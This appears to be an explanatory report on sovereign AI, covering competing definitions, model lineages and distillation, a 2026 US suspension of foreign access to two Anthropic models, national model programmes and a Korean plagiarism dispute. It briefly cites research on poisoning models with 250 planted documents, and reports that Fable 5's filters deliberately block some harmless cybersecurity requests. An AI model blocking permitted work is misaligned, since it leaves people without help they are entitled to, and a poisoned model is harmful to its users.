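# Sovereign AI and the division of AI systems into national and institutional lineages

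## What is sovereign AI, and what would count as a separate lineage?

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence over which a state or an institution has effective control, either entirely or for chosen parts of the technology. Examples include a language model that a government funds in its national languages, AI that a defence ministry keeps on computers with no link to the internet, and a model that a company runs on its own premises so that no supplier sees its data. The government, the ministry and the company all depend on AI that someone else makes, usually in the United States or China, and want to reduce that dependence or at least choose its terms.

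The idea of sovereign AI grew out of older disputes about the internet. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, trace it to China's policy of "cyber sovereignty", which a white paper set out in 2010, and the European Union's "digital sovereignty", an attempt to write rules for the digital economy that the rest of the world would follow. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, finds the notion itself in European policy discussions from around 2020. He credits Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, with popularizing it after he took it up on an earnings call in November 2023. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, quote Huang telling a Paris conference that same month that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI".

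If many governments and firms take control of their AI, their systems might remain variations on a few American and Chinese models, or they might become separate lineages that behave differently and no longer draw on one another. Some writers call such a split "speciation", after the division of one biological species into several. Telling the two outcomes apart requires some knowledge of how developers make a model.

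### How developers make a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pre-training, they repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and the slant of its sources, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

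Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the method behind ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that it scores well. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, give the quantity to maximise as

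E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is a prompt, y the model's answer, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. E stands for the average over many prompts and answers. D_KL measures how far the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible answers, and β sets the penalty for that difference. The second term therefore keeps a post-trained model fairly close to its base. The change in behaviour can be large all the same. Baciak and colleagues cite a comparison in which human judges, looking at how well models followed instructions, preferred a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untreated GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

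The last stage is deployment, in which the developer or a customer puts the model on servers, adds standing instructions and filters, and connects it to documents and other software. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over a network. Others release open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter a copy.

Developers can skip pre-training by starting from a model with published weights, which is why so many "new" models have foreign ancestors. They can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, or merge it with others by combining their parameters into a single set. They can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires no access to the other model's weights.

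### The AI stack

A finished AI model needs other resources and technology to be useful. Together with the model, these are usually called the AI stack: energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications, with each layer depending on the ones below. Writers divide the stack differently. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, starts with the popular five-layer cake (energy, chips, infrastructure, models, applications) and adds data, talent, capital, research, governance and security. Tanner and colleagues start lower, with minerals, and include networks and technical standards.

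Almost no one controls the full AI stack. Dale traces the supply chain for chips. Nvidia designs them in the United States, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which contain American components. China has a domestic firm at each of these steps, and Dale writes that, on a strict reading, it is arguably the only AI-sovereign nation. But that reading doesn't require the firms to match their best foreign competitors. In mid-2025, when Dale was writing, only ASML could supply the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and American pressure kept it from selling them to China. Dale argues that the United States has sovereignty in practice because it can pressure the foreign firms it needs. Tanner and colleagues also rank China as a leader in every layer, but conclude that almost no country can control the full stack.

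### Competing definitions

The term "sovereign AI" is vague partly because "sovereignty" has several meanings. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) sorts uses of the word into four senses from political theory. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses a border, and domestic sovereignty is effective authority inside it. Westphalian sovereignty means keeping outside powers out of a state's affairs, while international legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. A government can have some of these without the others. For example, data in a Frankfurt data centre run by an American company may never leave Germany, but the company still answers to American courts.

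Nvidia's definition of sovereign AI has been influential. *What Is Sovereign AI?* (Lee, 2024), a post on the company's blog, defines it as a nation's capability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Wang (2025) adopts this nearly unchanged in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, a study of state power in four countries. The definition depends heavily on what "own" means. Lee's examples include a French supercomputer with 1,016 Nvidia processors, so infrastructure evidently counts as a nation's own if the nation (or a company in it) has bought it and keeps it at home. In a later version of the post, the company drops the word "sovereign" but asks for much the same things, including models trained and fine-tuned on local data and subject only to local laws.

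Cellucci and Singh set a stricter standard. As Baciak and colleagues summarise it, a state or institution must control the training data, the model, the infrastructure and the interaction (the prompts users type and the answers they get back). This summary allows a sovereign to develop, fine-tune or commission the model. In *Sovereign AI*, their own article for the homeland-security news site HSToday, Singh and Cellucci are more demanding. They want models built from the ground up or for a specific domain, "rather than fine-tuned variants of black-box commercial systems", and they compare running an outsourced model on local hardware to having a fort whose defence strategy somebody else has written. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) summarises another four-part list, proposed by Singh and Sengupta, which replaces interaction with norms, meaning the regulatory standards,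 safety protocols and ethical guidelines that govern a system.

*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes a "harder" notion of sovereignty, in which every component of a country's AI stack is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which the government keeps regulatory leverage and limited strategic control over its dependencies. HAI considers full independence too costly for most countries, but warns that the softer kind can give a false sense of security because vendors keep leverage too. Even "compute sovereignty", which covers a single layer of the stack, may refer to the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or the nationality of the chip supplier. For private companies, the term usually means operational control, with no national element.

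CSET argues for a different vocabulary. It points out that real stacks are hybrids and that policymakers have no good language for "partial sovereignty", which means controlling some layers while depending on outside suppliers for the rest. India, one of its examples, develops its own language models and data sets but imports processors and relies on American cloud services. The term is useful in practice because people who use it have to say which layers they mean. Without that list, "partly sovereign" conveys very little, since nearly every country controls something.

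Much of this literature has ties to companies with a commercial interest in AI. Meinhardt and colleagues report that sovereign AI brings Nvidia roughly $30 billion, about 14% of its revenue. Singh and Cellucci co-founded Ekta Inc., which develops sovereign AI systems for governments and institutions, and Baciak works there too. Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Brookings, which co-published the report by Tanner and colleagues, lists several of the same firms as donors. Both institutions state that donors do not shape their findings. Nvidia's definition of sovereign AI suits a company that sells hardware, and Singh and Cellucci's suits one that sells custom models, though none of these ties refutes a definition.

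### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a health ministry outside China downloads Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its engineers fine-tune the model on national clinical guidelines and run it on Nvidia chips in a state-owned data centre. No prompt or answer leaves the building. Is this sovereign AI?

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, as Lee puts it | Unclear | The data centre and staff are domestic, but a foreign team produced the foundation model, mostly from foreign data |
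| Cellucci and Singh, as Baciak and colleagues summarise them | Three parts of four | Fine-tuning satisfies the model requirement; the original training data remain outside the ministry's control |
| Singh and Cellucci in HSToday | No | The ministry has adapted an outsourced model |
| "Harder" sovereignty in Stanford HAI | No | The model and the chips are foreign |
| "Softer" sovereignty in Stanford HAI | Yes, within limits | The ministry can run, alter or replace the model |
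| Partial sovereignty in CSET | Partly | The ministry controls the data centre, its own data and the application |

CSET describes a similar real arrangement. The Chinese firm Zhipu AI markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, combining its models with hardware on the customer's premises. CSET judges that the buyers host their AI locally but remain dependent on Chinese technology.

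How dependent they remain varies with the terms. Alibaba cannot take back a file stored in the ministry's data centre, whereas a company that sells access over a network can end the service. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore treat open weights as a meaningful way to reduce dependence at the model layer, though one that usually still requires other people's chips and cloud systems. The ministry would also need Alibaba or another supplier for a better version, and it would not fully know what went into the model. Singh and Cellucci cite research in which 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model of any size, and infer that every model probably carries many hidden compromises. That inference goes well beyond the research, which shows how few documents an attacker needs, but not whether anyone has attacked a given model. A national model trained on text from the open web would run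 the same risk.

The ministry's system is sovereign on at least one reasonable definition even though it descends from Qwen, so control of a system is separate from its ancestry. Conversely, a national laboratory could start a new lineage by pre-training a model from scratch on rented American servers, while controlling very little of the stack beneath it.

### Three tests of divergence

A lineage is a series of models, each built from the parameters or outputs of earlier ones. Baciak and colleagues observe that most sovereign models are transformers (the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models) and that their developers post-train them with variants of the same method. These similarities alone do not place the models in the same lineage, because two laboratories can use the same design and methods to train models that start from different random parameters and share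 no ancestor.

The claim that AI is dividing into separate lineages contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Models differ in **descent** if they have different ancestors. Developers' documentation often settles this, and comparing the weights can help where it does not. Distillation makes descent harder to establish, because a distilled model may share no parameters with its parent. Pre-training on web data also blurs descent, since the web now holds a great deal of machine-written text and a model trained on it inherits a little from many others. A workable rule is to count deliberate use of another model's weights or outputs and to ignore machine-written text collected incidentally from the web.

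Lineages can also be compared by behaviour, that is, by whether their models answer the same question differently. A fair comparison gives both models identical prompts in the same language, and repeats them many times because a single model's answers vary from one run to the next. It also needs a baseline, because two models from rival firms in one country will disagree on plenty of questions. A gap between an American and a Chinese model is evidence of a national difference only if it exceeds that ordinary disagreement. Filters complicate the comparison further, since a model may refuse a question on its maker's website but answer it when someone runs the weights elsewhere without the filter.

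Two lineages are isolated if traits have stopped passing between them. A trait can be a skill, a habit of refusal, a political slant or a hidden flaw. If developers in one country keep distilling or fine-tuning models from another, the lineages are not isolated, even if their models currently give very different answers. Evidence that copying has stopped is stronger than evidence of a ban, because developers may ignore or evade a ban.

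The results can differ. Fine-tuning can change how the health ministry's copy of Qwen answers questions about abortion or end-of-life care without changing its ancestry. And two models with no common ancestor may answer almost alike because their developers trained them on much the same text. So each claim needs its own evidence. Announcing a sovereignty initiative shows that a government wants AI of its own, but not what the eventual model will descend from, how it will answer, or what its developers will copy. Baciak and colleagues nonetheless say that the initiatives Estonia, Singapore and Rwanda announced at Davos in January 2026 confirm their prediction of speciation.

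### The comparison with biological speciation

Biologists commonly define a species as a group of populations that can breed with one another but not with outsiders. New species often arise through geographic isolation, or allopatric speciation. A barrier, such as a strip of land rising through a sea, cuts a population in two, and genes stop passing between the halves. Each half accumulates its own mutations, some of which spread by chance and others because they suit local conditions. After enough generations, the two populations are too different to produce fertile young together, even if the sea breaks through again.

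Baciak and colleagues draw this comparison as part of a formal argument that different national requirements call for different models, with regulation and culture taking the place of the land barrier. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that different designs suit different places, not that traits can't pass between them. They also use "speciation" loosely. In their history, they call the release of ChatGPT a "speciation event", though it was a product launch built on an existing type of model.

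They concede that biological evolution is undirected, whereas technology involves deliberate design, investment and strategy. This affects how long a difference can last, because a developer who finds that a national model has fallen behind in mathematics can try to fix it in the next round of training, while a population of fish cannot decide to recover a trait it lost ten thousand generations ago.

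Copying between unrelated lines is a more serious difficulty, and Baciak and colleagues do not list it among their limitations. Genetic distance is a barrier to interbreeding among animals, but a student model can learn from a teacher of quite different ancestry and design, because distillation works through text. Methods also spread between lines through published research. Bacteria are a better comparison than animals because they can take up genes from distant relatives. Merging is closer to interbreeding, since it generally works best between models that share a base, but a developer who cannot merge two models can often distil one into the other.

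The barriers between AI lineages also differ from those between biological species, because a government can reverse a ban on foreign models. If developers on the two sides then resumed copying from each other without difficulty, their years apart would not have made the lineages separate species in the biological sense.

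## Why do governments want AI under their own control?

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from the two newest models of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, for 18 days. Researchers had warned for years that countries without competitive AI of their own could lose access to the best systems, and this was a concrete case. The order is also a good test of governments' stated reasons for wanting sovereign AI, because a national model would have solved only some of the problems it caused.

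### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both are versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

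Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter from the Department of Commerce ordering the company to suspend all access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the order was legally a licence requirement: the company needed American permission before any foreign national used either model. Without licences, this amounted to a ban. The government was concerned that people might get round Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic objected that models already on the market carried comparable risks, though it had an obvious commercial interest in that view.

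Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that customers shared one cloud service, which made a selective block impractical. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud division withdrew the models for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available to everyone.

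### The deemed-export rule

Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If an Indian engineer reads controlled chip designs in a California office, the designs are treated as exported to India, and her employer may need a licence to show them to her. A deemed re-export is the equivalent abroad, for instance when a London firm that lawfully holds the designs shows them to an Indian employee.

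The June order applied this reasoning to a chatbot. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the Commerce Department's later letter lifting the controls, which ends the licence requirement for transfers "including deemed export or deemed reexport". Under the order, a Texas company with one Canadian programmer therefore had a compliance problem even if it never dealt with anyone abroad.

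Employees may also use a controlled model without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, points out that many firms build models into their sales software, coding tools and automated agents. These tools may send an employee's request to a controlled model, particularly if they switch to the newest version automatically. To comply, a firm would have to trace every route by which requests reach the model and know the nationality of everyone making them. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models.

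Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had focused on chips and the machines that make them. The government issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it without a general rule being published first. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the letter's authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

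It is debatable whether the law reaches that far. A customer of a hosted model receives answers but not the weights or source code, so it isn't obvious what Anthropic would be exporting. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the order raised legal questions about using export controls to regulate access to models at all. Loveless gives the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and officials who fear that a foreigner could unlock dangerous capabilities are being cautious if they stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

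### Who lost access, and when it returned

Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, judges the disruption minimal because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few organisations abroad had come to rely on it. The partners in Project Glasswing had more to lose. Shin (2026), in *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership*, reports that the controls directly harmed South Korean agencies and companies that had only just joined.

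The European Union's position is less clear. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a company blog post, claims that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access it had gained eleven days earlier. Eleven days before the order was 1 June, when Mythos 5 had not yet been released, so ENISA had at most an earlier model or a promise of access. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, from 16 June, reports that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos and that no European bank had it.

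Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some of them. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign. In a note added on 1 July, Anthropic announced the return of both models but did not list the partners.

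The lifting came with conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland. Anthropic also offered American officials earlier access to its models for testing. In the same month, OpenAI, its main American rival, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested this. Foreign customers therefore had to consider the government's informal influence over who gets new models first, as well as its formal orders.

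### How other governments reacted

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He called the order another reason for Europe to strengthen its own technology. Canada's leader drew a similar lesson about relying on a few powerful American firms, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

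In practice, governments mostly asked to have their access restored. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France a few days after the order. Diplomats there discussed exempting "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban. Their main contact was Lutnick, who had signed the order. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen appealing to a "mutual interest" in sharing technology. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington but conceded that Europe also needed to catch up.

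Reports conflict on whether Britain sought an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, writes that Keir Starmer's government lobbied for one and was told there was "zero chance". Starmer's spokesman denied that the government had made any such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, a Russian report that draws on the New York Post and Politico.

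The order also worried the public bodies that test advanced models for danger. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted Washington to share relevant information before it took similar action again. In September, Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, the first time it had left the institute out. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times, says that similar American organisations did get access and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. But Anthropic had not explained its decision, and the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the evidence of such a shift is weak.

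### Three motives

CSET lists national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power as the main reasons for pursuing sovereign AI, but not the only ones.

**National interest** covers security and prosperity, including the protection of domestic industry, trade and jobs. CSET's clearest document is the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which predicts that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain wealth and military strength from the technology. The plan calls for more data centres, chip factories and energy at home, less dependence on foreign supply chains, and exports of complete American AI systems. So even the United States, the leading supplier, has a sovereignty programme. Having the developers at home also lets a government withhold their products from everyone else, as the June order shows.

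**Technological sovereignty** means controlling sensitive data and critical infrastructure and not relying on foreign technology. A week after the ban ended, the European Commission published an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) summarises the Commission as accepting that most frontier capabilities come from outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who can have them. The Commission was already working on the problem before the ban. *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) describes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to ensure that Europe's access to strategically important AI does not depend on the discretion of foreign states.

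**Soft power** is influence through attraction, such as when other countries adopt one's standards, culture or values. CSET uses the term both for American and Chinese efforts to spread their own and for other countries' wish to resist those efforts. Its main example is Singapore, whose National AI Strategy urges the country to "connect to global networks" and "pool resources among the like-minded". Those phrases concern cooperation more than influence. Singapore's open models for Southeast Asian languages are a better example, because neighbouring countries can adopt them.

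The three categories overlap, as CSET acknowledges. CSET lists the United States under national interest, even though the American hope of setting global standards is a bid for soft power, and it attributes all three motives to India. The categories are also broad enough to hide quite different aims that a government may have for its AI. For example, protecting patients' records and keeping a national language in use both require some control over technology, but not the same technology.

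### Data, language and economic gains

When a hospital or tax office uses a model on a foreign company's servers, it sends that company its prompts, which may contain people's records. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, a valid legal demand can oblige an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the server is abroad. Suppliers also have their own reasons for keeping such data. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study and stop attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. This may well make the model safer, but it also leaves a month of prompts open to legal demands.

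Language is a separate concern. A model trained mostly on English and Chinese text has had fewer examples of Khmer or Marathi in its training data, and its information about the places where people speak them may come largely from outsiders. Singapore says it wants its models to represent Southeast Asia better, and India supports several efforts in its own languages. A government concerned only about language might be content with a foreign supplier whose models served its citizens well.

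The economic motive concerns where the profits, jobs and skills end up. Key worries that if such blocks became frequent, British companies building on American models would always lag behind their American rivals, and American firms would see less reason to hire in London. French President Emmanuel Macron wants to use public spending to counter such dependence. CSET reports that in November 2025 he called for a European preference in public procurement and for sovereignty criteria in selecting AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing sites. Europe starts far behind. Semafor put the reported valuation of Mistral, France's leading AI company, at around $23 billion in June 2026, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's.

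Countries also gain from using AI made elsewhere, and this can outweigh the benefits of making their own. CSET observes that rapid adoption may matter more than sovereignty to a country behind the frontier. If a government steers its firms towards a weaker national model, they may lose more in productivity than the country keeps in licence fees. The loss would depend on how much weaker the model is and how demanding the work is.

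### Which motives require a national model?

The simplest protection against a cut-off is to have more than one supplier. The June order named two models from one company, and a customer could have moved to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor the same evening. Greenberg Traurig notes that switching still requires checks on data handling, contracts and the quality of the replacement. For routine work, these checks are an inconvenience. In Anthropic's own tests, several other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also do the task that had prompted the order.

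Two American suppliers answer to the same government. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were unavailable, so a customer who wanted the newest American model had trouble getting one from either company. To be protected, a customer needs suppliers under different governments, but few suppliers offer the most capable models.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in The Decoder, thinks that Europe cannot build a competitor to Mythos or Fable 5 and should not try. He would secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. A contract with the supplier alone would not have preserved access in June, because Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department whatever it had promised its customers. Solicitors Journal advises lawyers to rethink the clauses on export control, suspension and force majeure (events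 outside a party's control). Such clauses can settle who bears the loss, but they cannot keep a model running against a government's order. Röttger's proposal therefore depends on the trade threats and investments, which could influence the American government directly. The "trusted partners" scheme would have been an arrangement of that kind, but Washington ended the ban without announcing any exemption for allies.

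Open weights offer a different protection, since a developer cannot withdraw a copy that a ministry already runs on its own computers. Solicitors Journal describes the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. The policy failed because encryption software became freely available around the world. Hosted frontier models are much easier to control than encryption was, but published weights are more like encryption software, except for the hardware needed to run them.

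An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes open-weight models, supplies another argument for keeping a model in-house. The company's security team reportedly responded using an open-weight model on its own machines. Logs of an attack can contain passwords and customers' data, which a security team may not want to send to an outside company. The provider of a hosted model may also block requests the team needs to make. Anthropic, for example, deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some harmless cybersecurity requests so as to catch more of the harmful ones. If the account is right, the team needed a capable model that nobody else could restrict during an emergency. This argument for local control holds wherever the model came from, but the incident doesn't show how well a hosted model without those restrictions would have done the same job.

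The protection that released weights offer may not extend to later versions. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told reporters that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing their weights, and concluded that Europe needs several providers of its own. American export policy can also restrict access to the chips that large models need.

Other researchers want Europe to build frontier models itself. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin argued that American models can disappear at any time, "sometimes for opaque reasons". The June order supports his point about opaque reasons. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and customers abroad could not tell whether that had influenced the decision. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for shared investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing, an "Airbus moment"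 named after the aircraft maker that European countries built up jointly.

But a national model would have to be nearly as good as the one it replaces. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years and that Europe lacks the data centres and power generation for a new competitor. A weaker model could keep an office working through a ban, but it would be little use to a security team that needs to find the flaws a Mythos-class attacker would find. The June order therefore strengthens the case for a national model most in cybersecurity, where such a model is hardest to build.

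Most of the other motives require less. A government can keep its data away from foreign courts by running an open-weight model on computers that no foreign company operates. It may be able to improve performance in a national language by fine-tuning a foreign model, if that model has already learned enough of the language. Local firms can earn money from applications built on somebody else's model, although the profits and skills from building models go to the countries where the developers are. A country that wants other states to adopt its standards needs a product they will choose, and it could base that product on a foreign model too.

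Training a national model from scratch is most justified when a government needs assured access to future versions, full knowledge of the training data, or a domestic industry that makes models. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy views sovereignty more modestly, as the ability to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict. On that view, a well-chosen open-weight model and the computers to run it may be enough for many public services.

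## What have national programmes built, and from whose models?

National programmes get their models in four ways. Some developers pre-train a model from scratch on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so it is not derived from an earlier one. Others continue pre-training a foreign base model, usually on text in their own languages. A third group only fine-tunes a foreign model. The fourth approach, which takes the least work, is to host a foreign company's service in a domestic data centre, with that company remaining responsible for the model.

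The table is ordered from models trained from scratch to hosted foreign services. It includes a few private companies, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, because their governments depend on them for a domestic supply of models. B stands for billions of parameters. Several of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token; "active" is the number of parameters used per token. A dash means the detail is unknown or unannounced.

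| Country | Model | Size | Ancestor | Training chips | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 688B | None | Nvidia | July 2026 |
| South Korea | Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 250B, 15B active | None | Nvidia | July 2026 |
| South Korea | Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) | Under half of A.X K2 | None | Nvidia | July 2026 |
| India | Sarvam 30B and 105B | 30B, 105B | None | Nvidia | February 2026 |
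| India | EKA-1 (Soket AI) | 26.3B | None named | – | 2026 |
| India | Dhīr (ZenteiQ) | 2B, 5B | None named | Google TPU | 2026 |
| Switzerland | Apertus | 8B, 70B | None | Nvidia | September 2025 |
| Spain | ALIA-40B | 40B | None | Nvidia | 2025 |
| France | Mistral Large 3 | 675B, 41B active | None | Nvidia | December 2025 |
| Emirates | Falcon 180B | 180B | None | Nvidia | 2023 |
| Emirates | Jais | 13B | None | Cerebras | 2023 |
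| China | DeepSeek-V3 | 671B, 37B active | None | Nvidia | December 2024 |
| Britain | Lumen Sovereign (Cosine) | – | Probably an unnamed existing model | Nvidia | Due late 2026 |
| Singapore | Qwen-SEA-LION v4 | 32B | Qwen3 (China) | – | 2025 |
| Emirates | Jais, adapted version | 70B | Llama 2 (US) | Cerebras | 2024 |
| India | Sarvam-M | 24B | Mistral Small (France) | – | 2025 |
| Ukraine | National language model | – | Reportedly Gemma (US) | – | Announced 2025 |
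| South Korea | Mistral's AI on Naver Cloud | – | Mistral (France) | – | – |

EKA-1 seems to have been trained from scratch, but this is an inference. Hindustan Times reports that Soket trained it on about 7.5 trillion tokens in English and India's 22 scheduled languages, which is the scale of a full pre-training run, and mentions no parent model. The evidence is clearer for Spain's ALIA-40B, which NVIDIA's *EMEA AI Model Builders*, a catalogue of models that run on the company's chips, describes as pre-trained from scratch. The catalogue lists 9.37 trillion tokens of training data, covering 35 European languages and code, for the collection that includes ALIA-40B.

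A country can build some models from scratch and adapt others from foreign ones, even under the same name. AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch in 2023, then built later versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The Emirati developers of Jais, an Arabic model, also started from scratch and added versions adapted from Llama 2 a year later. Sarvam, an Indian company, moved in the opposite direction, fine-tuning a French model in 2025 and releasing two models of its own the following February.

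Models from different countries can also be closely related. A Ukrainian model and a Singaporean one that both start from Gemma share most of what they learned in pre-training. In *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, Briski (2026) presents Nvidia's open models, including the Nemotron family of language models, as a foundation that European organisations can train further on local data and run on infrastructure they control. If many do so, Europe will have many "sovereign" models built on those of one American company.

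The last row of the table contains no national model. Mistral's *NAVER Cloud* describes an arrangement in which Korean factories use the French company's AI through a Korean cloud, without having to export their data. This protects the data well enough but adds nothing to Korea's own ability to make models.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea has set up a public competition with rules about which existing models an entry can be built from. In June 2025 its government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which was to produce a general-purpose model that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without a foreign laboratory. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for investors, puts the total government budget at about $350 million. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose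 five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry planned to judge them roughly every six months and drop one each time until two remained at the end of 2026.

The state supplied computers, data and help with recruitment. For the first round, it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and let the other three teams use them. It spent about $45 million on data for all the teams to share, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to hire researchers from abroad, though only Upstage accepted.

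The ministry's guidelines called for a model that a domestic team had developed from design through pre-training, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* reports that the guidelines did not explicitly require development "from scratch" without any outside component. The guidelines also set a target of 95% of the performance of leading global models, which gave the teams a good reason to use any outside components that worked.

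All five teams presented their models on 30 December 2025, and accusations followed within days. The accusations concerned different parts of the technology, and the result depended on which part was involved.

Ko Seok-hyun, the head of another AI start-up, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals passing between a network's layers, and found 96.8% similarity in some sections. Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed its full training record.

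Ko's figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Analysts usually compare weights by cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, and close to 0 if they are unrelated and their numbers are scattered around zero. But LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1 and remain positive, so even unrelated lists of them have a similarity close to 1. If two unrelated lists both have mean m and standard deviation s, their similarity will be about m² / (m² + s²). A standard deviation of 18% of the mean therefore gives a similarity of about 97% without any copying.

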